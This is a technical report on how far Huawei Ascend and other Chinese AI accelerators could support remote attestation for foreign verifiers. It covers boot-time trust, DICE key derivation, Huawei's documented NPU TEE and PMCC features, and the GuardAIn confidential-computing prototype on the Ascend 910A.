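# Security architecture of Huawei Ascend and other Chinese AI accelerators as a base for attestation

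## What must a chip contain to prove something about itself?

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks. It works alongside an ordinary processor in a server and does most of the computation needed to train or run a model. In attestation, a chip produces a signed report identifying itself and the software it has loaded, for someone who cannot inspect the machine in person. A hospital might require such a report before it sends patient records to a rented accelerator, and a company might require one before it releases the key that decrypts its model. Some AI governance proposals go further and would let a party in one country identify accelerators in another or check how their owners use them. Whether a foreign party could rely on a report from a Chinese accelerator depends first on the circuits and keys inside the chip.

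Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, sells the Ascend family, which it calls neural processing units (NPUs). In 2026 the family consists mainly of the 910C, 950PR and 950DT. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million of them this year: 750,000 of the 950PR, 430,000 of the 910C and 320,000 of the 950DT, though it calls this split uncertain. Hygon makes server processors and the DCU line of accelerators. Other Chinese accelerators include Cambricon's MLU series, the Kunlun series from Baidu's chip business, and the PPU from Alibaba's subsidiary T-Head. Moore Threads, MetaX, Biren, Enflame and Iluvatar CoreX are smaller specialists.

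### From power-on to a signing key

When a chip powers on, it first runs instructions from a small read-only memory in the silicon, which nobody can change after manufacture. Nothing runs before this code, so nothing on the chip can check it. It belongs to the root of trust, the small part that everything else relies on to be correct. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, January 2023), the Internet Engineering Task Force's reference description of attestation, uses the term for components that somebody has to vouch for because the device generates no evidence about them. Later checks would not catch a mistake or a back door at this level.

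The start-up code commonly reads the data it needs from eFuses, on-chip memory that the factory can write only once. One important item is a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the input changes) of the public key used to check the maker's firmware signatures. The other is a secret number or key that differs from chip to chip.

The first of these lets the chip perform secure boot. The start-up code fetches the next piece of firmware, compares the public key that came with it against the hash in the fuses, and checks the firmware's signature. If the signature is bad, the chip stops; otherwise the new firmware runs and checks the next piece in the same way. Measured boot follows the same sequence, but at each step it hashes the next piece, stores the hash and continues, whatever the hash is. Huawei's *Trusted Computing Framework*, part of the documentation for its Kunpeng server processors,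 makes the same distinction but calls measured boot "trusted boot".

A chip can have secure boot without measured boot, or the reverse. Secure boot blocks unsigned code but produces no record for an outsider to examine. It also accepts any code with a valid signature, including old firmware with known vulnerabilities. Measured boot records hashes of the software that loads but doesn't block any of it. The record is useful only if the software it describes can't rewrite it. Otherwise, a tampered bootloader could replace its own hash with that of the genuine one.

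Later in start-up, the operating system takes over, and its administrator can then read or change almost anything. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of the processor that neither can access. On current hardware, a TEE provides encrypted memory, detection of tampering with that memory, and a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026). A chip can attest without a TEE if an isolated part, often a dedicated security processor, protects the signing key and the measurements. But a remote party cannot tell a TEE from an imitation unless the TEE supports attestation.

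The signing key is usually put into the chip at the factory, in a step called key provisioning. The maker can generate the key on its own equipment and copy it in, but then anyone with access to that equipment can keep a copy. Encrypting the transfer doesn't fully solve this. As Birkholz and colleagues observe, the encryption key must itself have arrived securely, as must any key used to protect it, so the process ultimately depends on physical security. Alternatively, the chip can generate the key pair itself and release only the public key. The private key then never leaves the chip, but the factory still has to make sure that the public key it certifies came from the chip and was not substituted by someone on the production line.

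A certificate is a signed statement about a key. The maker's root key signs the certificate of an intermediate key, which signs the certificate of the next key, and so on down to the key in the individual chip. These certificates form the endorsement chain. Some of them can be generated at each boot. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes a network adapter in which the factory writes one certificate into write-protected memory and the chip generates more during boot.

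### One attestation, and the ways to cheat it

Suppose that a verifier (the party that checks an attestation) sits in Rotterdam and the accelerator in Shenzhen. The verifier draws a long random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the chip. The chip joins the nonce to its stored measurements and signs both together:

signature = Sign(private attestation key, nonce || measurements)

The symbol || means that one string follows the other. The chip returns the measurements, the signature and its certificates. The verifier traces the certificates up to a root key that it already holds and checks whether the maker has revoked any of them. It then checks the signature with the public key in the lowest certificate and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent. Finally, it compares the measurements with reference values, which are the hashes that approved firmware should produce. These values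 generally come from the maker.

Each part prevents a particular fraud. Without a nonce, the operator could record a good report, load altered firmware and replay the old report from then on. If the report were unsigned, the operator could fill in whatever hashes the verifier expects. A signature also needs a certificate chain, because anyone can generate a key pair on a laptop and sign with it. Without a revocation check, a key stolen from one chip could sign reports for any number of chips that do not exist. A chip that signs the nonce but no measurements identifies itself but not its software. Finally, a verifier without reference values can confirm that the measurements are authentic but cannot tell what software they represent.

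The root certificate must also reach the verifier by a route the operator does not control. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of Nvidia's H100 accelerator, Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University (2026) found that Nvidia's verifying software replaces the root certificate supplied by the GPU driver with a local copy. Otherwise, a compromised driver could supply a false root with a complete false chain beneath it.

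A report can pass every check and still be misleading. The nonce shows that the signature is recent, but not that the measurements are. A signature made in June can cover firmware hashes taken at start-up in March, and the report will not reveal an intruder who took over the running code in April. An operator can also relay every nonce to one uncompromised chip and present its answers as those of another machine. To prevent this, Birkholz and colleagues require a secure association between the evidence and the environment it describes. One such method ties the report to an encrypted connection, so that only the chip that produced the report can communicate over it. On Nvidia's Blackwell generation, according to Asad and Grunseid, the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation chain validates.

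Who checks the evidence also matters. Birkholz and colleagues separate the verifier from the "relying party", which acts on the verifier's result and may never see the evidence. If a chipmaker runs the only verifying service, a foreign ministry or customer receives the maker's signed verdict and has to trust that it is correct.

### Keys that depend on the firmware

The simplest design would use one fixed signing key for every report. Its weakness is that any firmware able to use the key can sign a false list of measurements. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, has a method that avoids this, the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE). It derives a chip's keys from the chip's secret and from the hash of the firmware, one stage at a time:

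next secret = F(current secret, H(next firmware))

H is a hash function and F is a one-way function, meaning that nobody can feasibly recover the secret input from its output. For the first stage, the Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) gives two acceptable forms. One hashes the unique device secret (UDS) together with the firmware's hash. The other protects the secret better by using HMAC, a keyed hash function, with the UDS as the key. The specification does not fix the algorithm, so a Chinese maker could build the same construction on SM3, China's national hash standard.

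Take a chip with a bootloader and, after it, the runtime firmware that controls the accelerator:

S1 = HMAC(UDS, H(bootloader))

S2 = HMAC(S1, H(runtime firmware))

The hardware computes S1, blocks all access to the UDS until the next reset and starts the bootloader. The bootloader computes S2, erases S1 and starts the runtime firmware, which uses S2 as the seed for its attestation key pair. If an intruder changes even one byte of the runtime firmware, its hash changes, which produces an unrelated S2 and an unrelated key pair. The intruder cannot recover the old private key, because that requires the old S2, which cannot be computed without S1, and the bootloader has erased S1. The bootloader may still certify the new key, but it can write the hash of the altered firmware into the certificate, where the verifier will find it. The Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2026),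 currently a draft for public review, defines certificate fields for such measurements. If the intruder alters the bootloader instead, S1 changes too, and the chip can no longer derive any key that the maker certified on the basis of the old S1.

Engineers need a debug port to halt a chip and read its memory, but an attacker could use it too. The 2024 specification requires that, with debugging on, reading the UDS either fails or returns an unrelated value such as all zeros. TrustedFirmware's *DICE Protection Environment*, the documentation of an open-source firmware project, also describes mixing the chip's lifecycle state into the first derivation, so a chip put back into a test state derives different keys than it does in service.

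DICE has limits that matter more to a foreign verifier than to an ordinary customer. The formula does not prevent rollback. If someone reinstalls last year's bootloader, its bugs return and the chip derives the same S1 as last year, for which the certificate may still be valid. The formula also does not keep the UDS secret from the maker. The Trusted Computing Group notes that the maker or the owner may know it, depending on how provisioning works. Anyone who has the UDS and the firmware hashes can compute S1 and S2 on an ordinary computer and sign reports for a chip that is switched off or was never sold. The standard also allows the maker to update the derivation code through its own secure process. The measurement does not include these updates, and the standard recommends that they leave the derived secret unchanged, so a verifier abroad would see no difference.

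### Six conditions

For a verifier in another country to rely on an accelerator's reports, all of the following have to hold.

1. The chip holds a unique key that nobody can extract.
2. The chip measures its firmware, including the code that controls the computation and not only the first stage of start-up.
3. The verifier can obtain the maker's root certificate.
4. Debug access is closed, and nobody can return the chip to old firmware.
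5. The protections withstand an owner who has the chip in hand.
6. There are grounds for believing that the silicon matches its description.

The first four are design features that a maker can document, but the fifth is a matter of degree. Birkholz and colleagues describe a range from isolation by the operating system, through TEEs, to special hardware that protects against people who open the package, disturb the power supply or clock to cause errors, or read keys from a chip's power use and radio emissions. A cloud provider that physically attacked its own accelerators would risk its business for one customer's data, whereas an owner who wants to deceive a foreign inspector may have months, a laboratory and many spare chips.

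The sixth requirement differs from the others because no signature can meet it. A certificate contains only the maker's claims about the chip. Whoever controls the root key can certify a key that exists only in software, or a chip with a backdoor, and the exchange between Rotterdam and Shenzhen would run exactly as before. According to Birkholz and colleagues, a verifier can trust a device either because an endorser such as the manufacturer vouches for it or because someone has analyzed the security of that specific device. A verifier that doubts the manufacturer can rely only on the security analysis.

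### How Nvidia's accelerators measure up

Nvidia's chips are the natural comparison because its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, brought the first commercial confidential-computing GPU to market. The H100 does well on the first three conditions. Gu and colleagues describe an identity key that is burned into fuses during manufacture and that only one security processor can access. The attestation report has 64 measurement records, and five certificates link its signing key to Nvidia's root. Online services supply the signed reference values and the certificates' revocation status.

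On the fourth point, NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the results that the company's verifying software returns. These include whether secure boot is on, whether debug facilities are on, and the versions of the driver and the graphics firmware, so a verifier can refuse a version it considers too old. The documentation is slightly out of date. Its architecture check names only Ampere and Hopper, but Asad and Grunseid describe attestation on the newer Blackwell chips.

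An accelerator is also only one part of a machine, so a remote party needs evidence from the host processor as well as the accelerator. Asad and Grunseid's servers, for example, produced one report from the GPU and another from the Intel processor. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend chips across 16 racks, so verifying the whole system would require evidence from every accelerator and its host. One component could perhaps collect and report that evidence.

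Nvidia's chips meet the last two conditions only in part. The threat model set out by Gu and colleagues excludes attackers who open the package to probe the wiring or memory, because they judge such attacks difficult and likely to destroy the chip. Much of the internal design is undocumented, so the researchers pieced it together from patents, driver code, a conference talk and a forum post by an Nvidia engineer. The talk and the patents disagreed about which internal processor performs attestation. When the researchers read about 4.2 million register positions with the protection switched on, 1,042 still returned values, and they found no public explanation of what most of these do. Nvidia's customers, too, must therefore largely trust the manufacturer on the sixth condition.

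## What security hardware does Huawei document in Ascend?

Huawei's fullest public account of Ascend security is its *Computing Infrastructure Security Technical White Paper* of 18 September 2025 (Huawei, 2025). It covers processors, storage, networks and cloud services in about fifty pages, of which roughly four concern Ascend. According to the white paper, Ascend has most of what attestation needs: a root of trust in the chip, secure boot, DICE, measurement of running software and remote attestation. But Huawei does not name the chip models that have these features, and it does not publish the format of an attestation report. Its product manuals add some detail, though much of it concerns small edge modules and older cards.

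### Root of trust and measurement

Huawei describes a hardware root of trust in the NPU and another in the baseboard management controller (BMC), the chip that powers on and supervises the server. These support secure boot and DICE, and Huawei says they protect against physical tampering and malicious code. Ascend servers also accept a standard trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that stores keys and start-up measurements for the host computer.

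A signed report could therefore come from the NPU, the BMC or the TPM. A TPM normally records what the host loaded. It holds nothing about the NPU's firmware unless another component passes it the hashes, and a verifier then has to trust that component too. The best evidence about the accelerator itself is a report signed by a key inside the NPU.

DICE would supply such a key, but Huawei documents little about its implementation beyond the name. It does not specify which firmware stages are included in the key derivation, so the chain might end at the first bootloader or continue to the firmware that controls the computation. It also does not explain who generates the chip's secret or whether the factory keeps a copy.

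Huawei describes measurement that continues after start-up, with checks on key files, the NPU's running status and mandatory access control policies, which are fixed rules about what each program may access. These checks could detect an intruder who takes over the running code after start-up, which ordinary measured boot would miss. They are useful only if the intruder cannot tamper with the measuring code, and Huawei does not identify which part of the chip runs that code.

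### The certification claim

Huawei says that outside evaluators have certified four pieces of code under Common Criteria at "EAL4/5+": the BSBC boot firmware, the BaseBIOS, the runtime firmware of the hardware security module (HSM, a protected unit that handles keys), and iBMC, the software that runs on the management controller.

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. The applicant, usually the maker, writes a security target, a document that defines the product and version under evaluation, the threats it should resist, the functions that resist them and the assumptions about its operating environment. An independent laboratory checks the product against the security target, and a certification body issues the certificate.

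The evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, indicate how thoroughly the laboratory evaluated the product. At EAL4 the laboratory examines the design and a sample of the source code, tests the product and searches for weaknesses. EAL5 requires a more rigorous design description and resistance to more capable attackers. A plus sign after the level means the applicant added requirements beyond the standard package. For smart-card chips the added requirement is often resistance to highly skilled attackers with laboratory equipment, but it can also be only that the maker has a procedure for fixing reported flaws.

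If the claim is right, people outside Huawei have examined the boot code, which gives a foreign verifier more evidence than marketing material would. Still, a certificate covers only what the security target includes. If the target assumes that the server is in a guarded room, the laboratory need not test physical attacks by the chip's owner. The certificate also does not cover later firmware versions until someone evaluates them.

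Everything on Huawei's list is firmware or software, and iBMC runs on a different chip from the accelerator. The list omits the NPU's silicon, the driver and the trusted execution environment described below. Huawei gives no certificate numbers, versions or laboratory names, and it writes only "EAL4/5+" without specifying which of the four items reached which level.

### Inside the NPU TEE

Huawei describes a trusted execution environment on the accelerator, the NPU TEE, to keep an administrator from reading a customer's data. A root of trust can show what software started, but it does not provide this protection. The TEE's trust boundary surrounds the NPU and excludes the host's operating system, drivers, AI runtime framework and peripheral interfaces.

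In Huawei's account, a job runs roughly as follows:

1. The NPU starts from its root of trust and measures the software that it loads.
2. A "TEE extension component" connects the NPU to a trusted interconnection bus and isolates the NPU's memory.
3. The NPU places the job's data in private memory. During inference, this includes the user's inputs, the model's parameters, intermediate results, the working space of each operation and the KV cache, which holds data about earlier text so that a language model need not recompute it for every new word.
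4. The component blocks any attempt by the ordinary part of the system, including its administrator, to read that memory.
5. When a user's task ends, the NPU clears and releases the memory before it switches to another user.
6. For a remote party, the NPU produces a measurement report with its identity and security status.

The design relies mainly on the extension component, but Huawei does not specify whether it is a circuit, firmware or both. Huawei could add it to accelerators already in service only if it is entirely firmware. Huawei describes the private memory as isolated but does not mention encryption. Isolation stops software from reading the memory through the chip, whereas encryption would also protect against someone who taps the memory's wiring. Huawei describes clearing data when a task ends normally, but not after a crash or sudden reset, either of which could leave data behind.

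Data also needs protection on its way into the NPU. Huawei says that PyTorch and vLLM, two common software packages for AI models, work without changes to the model or service. Such software ordinarily runs on the host and handles unencrypted prompts there. If the host is untrusted, a user needs either an encrypted channel that ends inside the NPU or a second protected area on the host processor. Huawei's combined platform uses the second option, linking the NPU TEE to a TEE on its Kunpeng processors. A verifier would then need evidence from both TEEs.

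Huawei's summary extends the protection to training and fine-tuning, but its detailed description of private memory covers only inference. A training job often runs on hundreds of chips, and Huawei lists confidential computing across clusters among its future plans. A report from one NPU would not show that its links to other NPUs are protected.

The measurement report is the part that matters most to verifiers outside China, but Huawei describes it in half a sentence. "Security status" could mean a full list of firmware hashes, a version number or a single pass mark. Huawei does not state whether the report includes a verifier's nonce, which algorithm signs it or whose root key the signature relies on. This description is not enough for a foreign verifier to write software that checks an Ascend report.

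### Disguising the model: PMCC

Huawei also offers Privacy and Model Confidential Computing (PMCC), which disguises the model's weights and the user's data so that the hardware can compute on them without exposing the originals. Huawei inserts small "obfuscation operators" into the calculations. These use secret values called obfuscation factors, which the NPU generates and stores in its protected area. The factors are specific to one NPU, so the disguised model runs only on hardware with the matching values.

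Huawei does not publish the transformation. A textbook example shows how such a disguise can work. Suppose that one layer of a model multiplies an input x by a matrix of weights W, giving y = xW. The owner picks two secret invertible matrices, A and B, and stores only disguised versions of the input and weights:

x′ = xA

W′ = A⁻¹WB

The NPU multiplies the two:

x′W′ = xAA⁻¹WB = yB

Multiplying by B⁻¹ then recovers y. Someone who copies x′ and W′ from memory gets neither the input nor the weights directly. Real models contain nonlinear steps, which do not work on arbitrarily mixed inputs. A practical scheme must therefore use simpler disguises, such as reordering the numbers, or briefly remove the disguise inside a protected area. Simple disguises can leak information, however. Reordering leaves every number intact, so an attacker with a similar open model might match the two and work out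 the order.

PMCC might avoid this weakness, but outsiders cannot tell without seeing the algorithm. Huawei claims that even an attacker with high-level system permissions cannot recover the plaintext, but it publishes no proof or test of this.

PMCC has two modes. In client mode, the user's device disguises the request and restores the answer, so the server never has the plaintext. In server mode, the server does both, which requires fewer changes on the user's side but temporarily exposes the data to the server. Client mode requires the client to have a secret that matches the factors inside the NPU, and the two must agree on it without revealing it to the host. Attestation would be the natural way to verify that the other end is a genuine NPU, but Huawei does not describe the exchange.

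Huawei reports that PMCC reduces end-to-end performance by under 1% when it protects only inference data, and by around 5% when it protects the weights, with or without the data. Huawei does not give the model, chip or test method behind these figures.

PMCC helps a foreign verifier only indirectly. Tying a model to one NPU implies that the chip can keep its own secret, which is the first of the six conditions. But a secret that unlocks a model cannot necessarily sign reports, and Huawei does not connect model unlocking to report signing.

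### What the product manuals show

Manuals are a useful check on the white paper because they describe functions that an administrator can run. The manuals differ sharply between product lines.

**Edge modules** are small boards that run AI models in cameras, machines and local cabinets. Huawei's *efuse-tool工具介绍*, an introduction to a tool for burning eFuses, uses the Atlas 200I DK A2 developer kit as its example. The kit contains an Ascend 310B, a much smaller chip than Huawei's data-centre accelerators. An administrator logs in as root, updates the firmware and driver, restarts the board and checks a fuse field called "hboot2". In the example the field is still blank, and a second command burns it. Huawei warns that burning is irreversible and that a mistake could permanently affect the product's functions.

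The field's name suggests a connection with start-up, but Huawei does not explain whether it holds a key hash, a switch that turns on a check or something else. The tool shows that Huawei leaves at least one fuse field open to the kit's owner. If that field controlled secure boot, the kit would arrive with secure boot off.

The same boards lack at least some of the certificate functions in npu-smi, Huawei's command-line tool for querying and configuring Ascend chips. In *读取证书过期阈值*, the manual page for reading the certificate-expiry threshold, the entries for the Atlas 200I DK A2, Atlas 500 A2 and Atlas 200I A2 are all "N" (unsupported), except one "NA" under virtual machines. The page's sample output is an error message.

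The Atlas 300I, an older inference card, plugs into a server and carries four Ascend 310 chips. According to Huawei's *Atlas 300I Inference Card User Guide (Model 3010) 31*, root users can read a "Die ID" for each chip. The ID helps with stock-keeping, but it proves nothing to a remote party because another machine could report the same number. Root users can also enable SSH, a remote login service, on the chips themselves, and Huawei then advises changing the passwords of two accounts, one of which is root. The card's owner can therefore log in to the accelerator's software with full rights, so any attestation would have to cover what the owner changed there.

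**Data-centre accelerators.** For the 910B generation, the most specific public evidence comes from outside Huawei. skills.sh's *npu-smi Command Reference* is a community guide whose writers checked it on a server with 910B3 chips in March 2026. It lists a command that shows the status of a "rootkey" and others that produce a certificate signing request, install certificates and display them. With a signing request, a device submits a public key to an authority for certification. This function is close to what attestation needs, and it implies that something on the accelerator's side holds a private key.

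However, the guide shows no output for these commands and warns that support varies by platform, so it does not establish that the root-key query worked on the 910B3. The certificates are also for TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. The administrator supplies the device's certificate, one from a certificate authority and one from a subordinate authority. Such a chain can show that a device belongs to a customer's network. An endorsement chain has to show that the chip came from Huawei, so it must lead to a root key that Huawei controls rather than one the administrator chose.

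Huawei's older model-encryption system works similarly. According to Huawei's *Checking the KMSAgent Status*, a program called KMSAgent works with an encryption tool to decrypt models on training and inference machines in computing centres. In the setup steps in Huawei's *Configuring Certificates*, the administrator downloads and imports a TLS certificate with its root and second-level certificates. The TLS certificate lets the program identify itself when it connects, but gives no evidence about the machine's firmware.

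### Signatures that an administrator can change

Huawei signs its Ascend software, and its *Signature Verification* describes a tool that checks an installation package against a signature file and a list of revoked certificates. An administrator runs the tool before installation but can skip it, so it is not a substitute for secure boot, which happens inside the chip and should not be optional for the administrator.

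A support note suggests that administrators also have some influence over later checks. Huawei's *驱动和固件版本回退失败* ("Driver and firmware rollback failed", 2024) covers a signature error that appears when someone tries to return to an older release. The remedy is to install driver version 22.0.3 or later with matching firmware, use an npu-smi command to set the signature setting "pkcs-enable" to 0, and try the rollback again. In npu-smi, 0 usually turns a function off, but the note describes this step as enabling it.

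The note describes a supported way to return to older firmware, at least in 2024 and on a product that Huawei does not name. It doesn't show that Ascend accepts unsigned firmware, since the older release may carry a valid signature in an older format. A verifier could tolerate such downgrades if the attestation report gave the firmware version, but without a published report format, the verifier can't know whether it does.

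Another npu-smi setting applies to programs for the AI CPU, the general-purpose cores within the NPU. Huawei's *查询AI CPU算子免权签持久化开关模式* documents a query for a switch that persistently exempts these programs from signature checks. The product on that page does not support the query, so the switch presumably exists for other models. On chips with the switch, a useful attestation report would include its position, because an owner could use it to load unsigned code after start-up without changing the boot measurements.

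Huawei's white paper describes a stricter access policy that prevents customers' own operators from accessing risky driver functions and limits which files and ports the cluster's management software can use. Huawei attributes this policy to "the next-generation Ascend platform", so it may be absent from the chips that most customers had in 2025.

### Which generation has what?

Huawei does not name the 910B or 910C as having any of the security features in its white paper. The paper refers to "Ascend NPUs" in general and mostly in the present tense, which suggests that at least some chips then on sale had the root of trust, secure boot and DICE. Those would have been the 910B and 910C, since the roadmap in Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* put the newer 950PR in the first quarter of 2026 and the 950DT in the fourth. The best-described attempt at confidential computing on a particular Ascend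 chip is a research prototype on the older 910A.

The documentation gap is widest for the Ascend 950, which by Epoch AI's estimate makes up about 70% of Huawei's AI chip production this year. Architects' Tech Alliance's *Huawei Ascend 950 NPU Architecture Deep Dive*, a secondary account, dates mass production of the 950PR to March 2026. Its summary covers computing modes, memory, number formats and the interconnect, but no security features. Huawei has a public guide to confidential computing on its new Kunpeng 950 host processor, but there appears to be no public equivalent for the Ascend 950. One may exist for customers only.

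Huawei also does not state whether an Ascend server arrives with secure boot enforced, the NPU TEE on or PMCC active. According to a notice at the front of the white paper, some or all of the features may fall outside what a customer has bought or is entitled to use, so buyers would have to check both their contract and their machine.

In the one deployment Huawei claims, its phone assistant, Celia, sends requests that a phone cannot handle to cloud servers where models run inside the Ascend confidential domain. This suggests that the NPU TEE is past the design stage. However, a cloud server receives data only after TPM-based attestation, and Huawei does not mention a separate report from the NPU. Huawei also runs both ends of this service, so it can check its own chips without publishing a root certificate or reference values.

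### Ascend against the six conditions

The scores below apply to what Huawei documents. The chips themselves may be better or worse.

| Condition | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A unique key that nobody can extract | DICE and PMCC both imply a secret in each chip. Huawei does not explain how the factory installs or protects it. | Claimed, without detail |
| 2. Measurement of all important firmware | Huawei describes measurement at start-up and during operation, but gives no list of measured components. | Claimed, without detail |
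| 3. Access to the maker's root certificate | The certificate commands concern TLS. The white paper identifies no Huawei root for NPU reports. | Not documented |
| 4. Closed debug access and no rollback | Huawei does not describe debug ports in the white paper. Its 2024 support note gives a way back to older firmware. | Doubtful |
| 5. Resistance to an owner with the chip in hand | Huawei claims protection against tampering, but the certificate level alone does not show which physical attacks a laboratory tried. | Claimed, without detail |
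| 6. Grounds for believing the silicon matches its description | The certification claim covers firmware and software. | Not met |

The third condition would be the easiest to meet. If the NPU already signs reports, Huawei could publish its root certificate, the report format and the reference hashes without changing the chip. An outside laboratory could then buy an Ascend server, send it a nonce and check whether the signed report verifies. The laboratory could also test the second and fourth conditions by loading older firmware and changing the signature settings to see whether the report changes.

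## What did the confidential-computing prototype on Ascend show?

Researchers at Huawei's Zurich laboratory built a confidential-computing system on the Ascend 910A, an older data-centre accelerator with 32 GB of memory. Their papers describe the security parts of an Ascend chip in more detail than Huawei's white paper or manuals do. *ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) presented a first version in July 2024. The final version, *GuardAIn* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2025), added tests of training and appeared in the proceedings of the May 2025 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE, 2025). Thorens is affiliated with ETH Zurich but did the work while at Huawei, so the project is not an outside check on the company's chips.

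GuardAIn is designed for a rented accelerator and three parties who distrust one another. The model provider wants to keep its weights secret, as does the data owner with its queries, while the cloud provider owns the machine and controls the host's operating system, drivers and AI software. GuardAIn treats the whole host as hostile and trusts only the NPU, whereas Nvidia's design also needs a TEE on the host processor. In *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator*, Vaswani, Volos and colleagues describe an earlier design for Graphcore's accelerators that also protects workloads from an untrusted host, but it required new hardware. Dhar and colleagues kept the 910A's hardware unchanged and added about 2,000 lines of code to its firmware and surrounding software.

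New firmware was enough to isolate memory on the 910A, so Huawei could perhaps add similar protection to chips already in service. But it has not publicly connected the prototype to its commercial NPU TEE.

### The parts of the 910A

| Part | Ordinary job | Job in the prototype |
|---|---|---|
| 32 AI Cores | Do the neural-network arithmetic | Run the decrypted model |
| 4 AI CPUs | Run general-purpose operations on Arm cores | Encrypt, decrypt and check programs |
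| Control CPU | Starts the chip, runs its firmware and manages the link to the host | Locks and unlocks memory, and blocks debugging commands |
| Task scheduler | Hands tasks to the AI Cores and AI CPUs | Checks the order of tasks and triggers the lock |
| Memory-management unit for host transfers (SMMU) | Translates the addresses that the host uses | Cuts the host off from the chip's memory |
| Hardware security module | Stores keys and performs cryptographic operations | Derives and holds the keys for each session |

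The SMMU matters because the host and the NPU share one range of memory addresses, and software on the host manages the table that maps the NPU's memory into it. This is convenient for programmers, but it lets a hostile administrator read almost anything on the accelerator.

Huawei programs a key into the chip's eFuses during manufacture. Dhar and colleagues call this key non-extractable and use it as the chip's identity. They also describe the control CPU checking that the firmware was signed with the manufacturer's "root key". These two tasks need different keys, a public one for checking signatures and a secret one for proving identity. The researchers don't distinguish between them or state whether the secret key differs from chip to chip. If every 910A had the same secret key, an attacker who extracted it from one chip could impersonate any other.

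### One multiplication, step by step

Dhar and colleagues explain the system using the example of multiplying two matrices, M3 = M1 × M2. The host's software turns this into three tasks: copy M1 and M2 to the NPU, multiply them, and copy M3 back. Each task runs a small compiled program called an operator. The task contains the operator's start address and the addresses of its data and some working space. The host puts the tasks in a queue and sends a command to execute them.

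On an ordinary 910A, the host could read all three matrices, replace an operator, or insert a fourth task into the queue. GuardAIn changes the sequence as follows.

1. The model provider and the data owner each agree on a secret key with the NPU. They use an authenticated Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties derive a shared secret over a line that others can read. The NPU derives its side from the root key and the measurement of its firmware, and it also sends a signed firmware version. This step defeats a host that runs a software imitation of the NPU, and it exposes one that has installed old firmware.
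2. The host copies the operators, the model's weights and the data to the NPU, all of them encrypted. Each piece carries a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that only someone with the right key can compute. The host can't read the material or alter it unnoticed.
3. When the host sends the execute command, the task scheduler has the control CPU delete the host's mappings from the SMMU. Decryption starts only after the control CPU confirms the deletion. A host that waits for the unencrypted matrices to appear has lost access by then, and interrupting the chip halfway doesn't restore it.
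4. The chip checks the order of the tasks and the code of each operator, which defeats a host that has added, removed or rearranged tasks.
5. The AI CPUs decrypt everything in place and the AI Cores multiply the matrices.
6. The AI CPUs encrypt M3 with the data owner's key. The chip then wipes the inputs and gives the host access to the encrypted result. The host learns nothing from M3, and neither does a dishonest model provider whose operator has copied private data into the output.

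The control CPU enforces two further rules to prevent leaks. It rejects any output address that is already in use, because a host could otherwise assign M3 to memory that already holds the model, and the data owner would receive pieces of the model along with the answer. It also blocks the commands that engineers use to inspect memory and measure how long operators take.

### How the chip checks the tasks

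Dhar and colleagues call step 4 task attestation. It uses two keys: K_M, which the model provider shares with the NPU, and K_D, which the data owner shares with it. For the operators B1, B2 and B3, the model provider computes a code for each and then one code for the whole sequence:

b1 = MAC(K_M, B1), and likewise b2 and b3

b = MAC(K_M, b1 || b2 || b3)

The model provider sends b to the data owner. The host decides where in memory the operators will go, say at addresses 0x10, 0x20 and 0x30, and sends this list to the data owner too. The data owner authenticates both:

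P1 = MAC(K_D, list of addresses)

P2 = MAC(K_D, b)

When the execute command arrives, the task scheduler reads the starting addresses from the tasks actually in the queue, recomputes P1 and aborts if the result differs. An AI CPU then goes to each address in order, decrypts the operator there and checks its code. It recomputes b and P2 from these codes.

The chip needs both checks because the data owner can't tell whether the host's list is correct. Suppose the host adds a fourth task to copy some of the weights into the output. If it adds the task after the data owner has authenticated three addresses, P1 fails. If it submits four addresses from the start, P1 passes but P2 fails, because the chip finds four operators and the model provider authenticated only three.

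Neither code, as published, covers the addresses of a task's data. The host could apparently keep the right operator but swap the addresses of M1 and M2. The chip would then compute M2 × M1, which generally differs from M1 × M2. The rule about output addresses doesn't prevent this, and Dhar and colleagues don't discuss it.

### What the protection costs

The researchers compared protected and unprotected runs on the same chip. For inference, they processed one request at a time and fixed the model's settings so that the same input always gave the same output. They found no loss of accuracy. For training, they used small models, because training even Llama 2 7B takes about 184,000 GPU hours.

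| Workload | Setting | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-neo-125M, inference | 50 tokens of input | 16.03% |
| GPT-neo-125M, inference | 2,000 tokens | 0.91% |
| Llama3-ChatQA-1.5-8B, inference | About 2,000 tokens | 0.028% |
| NanoGPT-162M, training | Tiny Shakespeare text, batches of 4 | 0.16% |
| ResNet-152, training | Small images, batches of 256 | 0.0003% |

Encryption time grows in proportion to the length of the input, while the model's computation, according to the researchers, grows with the square of that length. The relative overhead of encryption therefore falls as inputs get longer. It is also lower for larger models, which do more arithmetic on each token.

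Model loading slows down more, but it happens only once per session. GuardAIn added 0.17 seconds to GPT-neo's loading time, more than half the ordinary loading time in most tests. For Llama 2 7B, changing the memory mappings took about seven seconds when the chip handled memory in 4 KB pages. With 1 GB pages, each change took about 15 microseconds, so the delay would almost disappear.

These results make a good case that one NPU can protect a model that fits in its memory without slowing down much. They don't carry over to large training runs, in which many chips constantly exchange intermediate results that GuardAIn would have to encrypt. The 910A's links to other NPUs carry 60 gigabytes (480 gigabits) per second, while its four AI CPUs together encrypt at most 6.1 gigabytes per second. Dhar and colleagues conclude that most ways of splitting a model across chips would need dedicated encryption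 hardware. The exception is to give each chip a full copy of the model and its own share of the requests, which works for inference.

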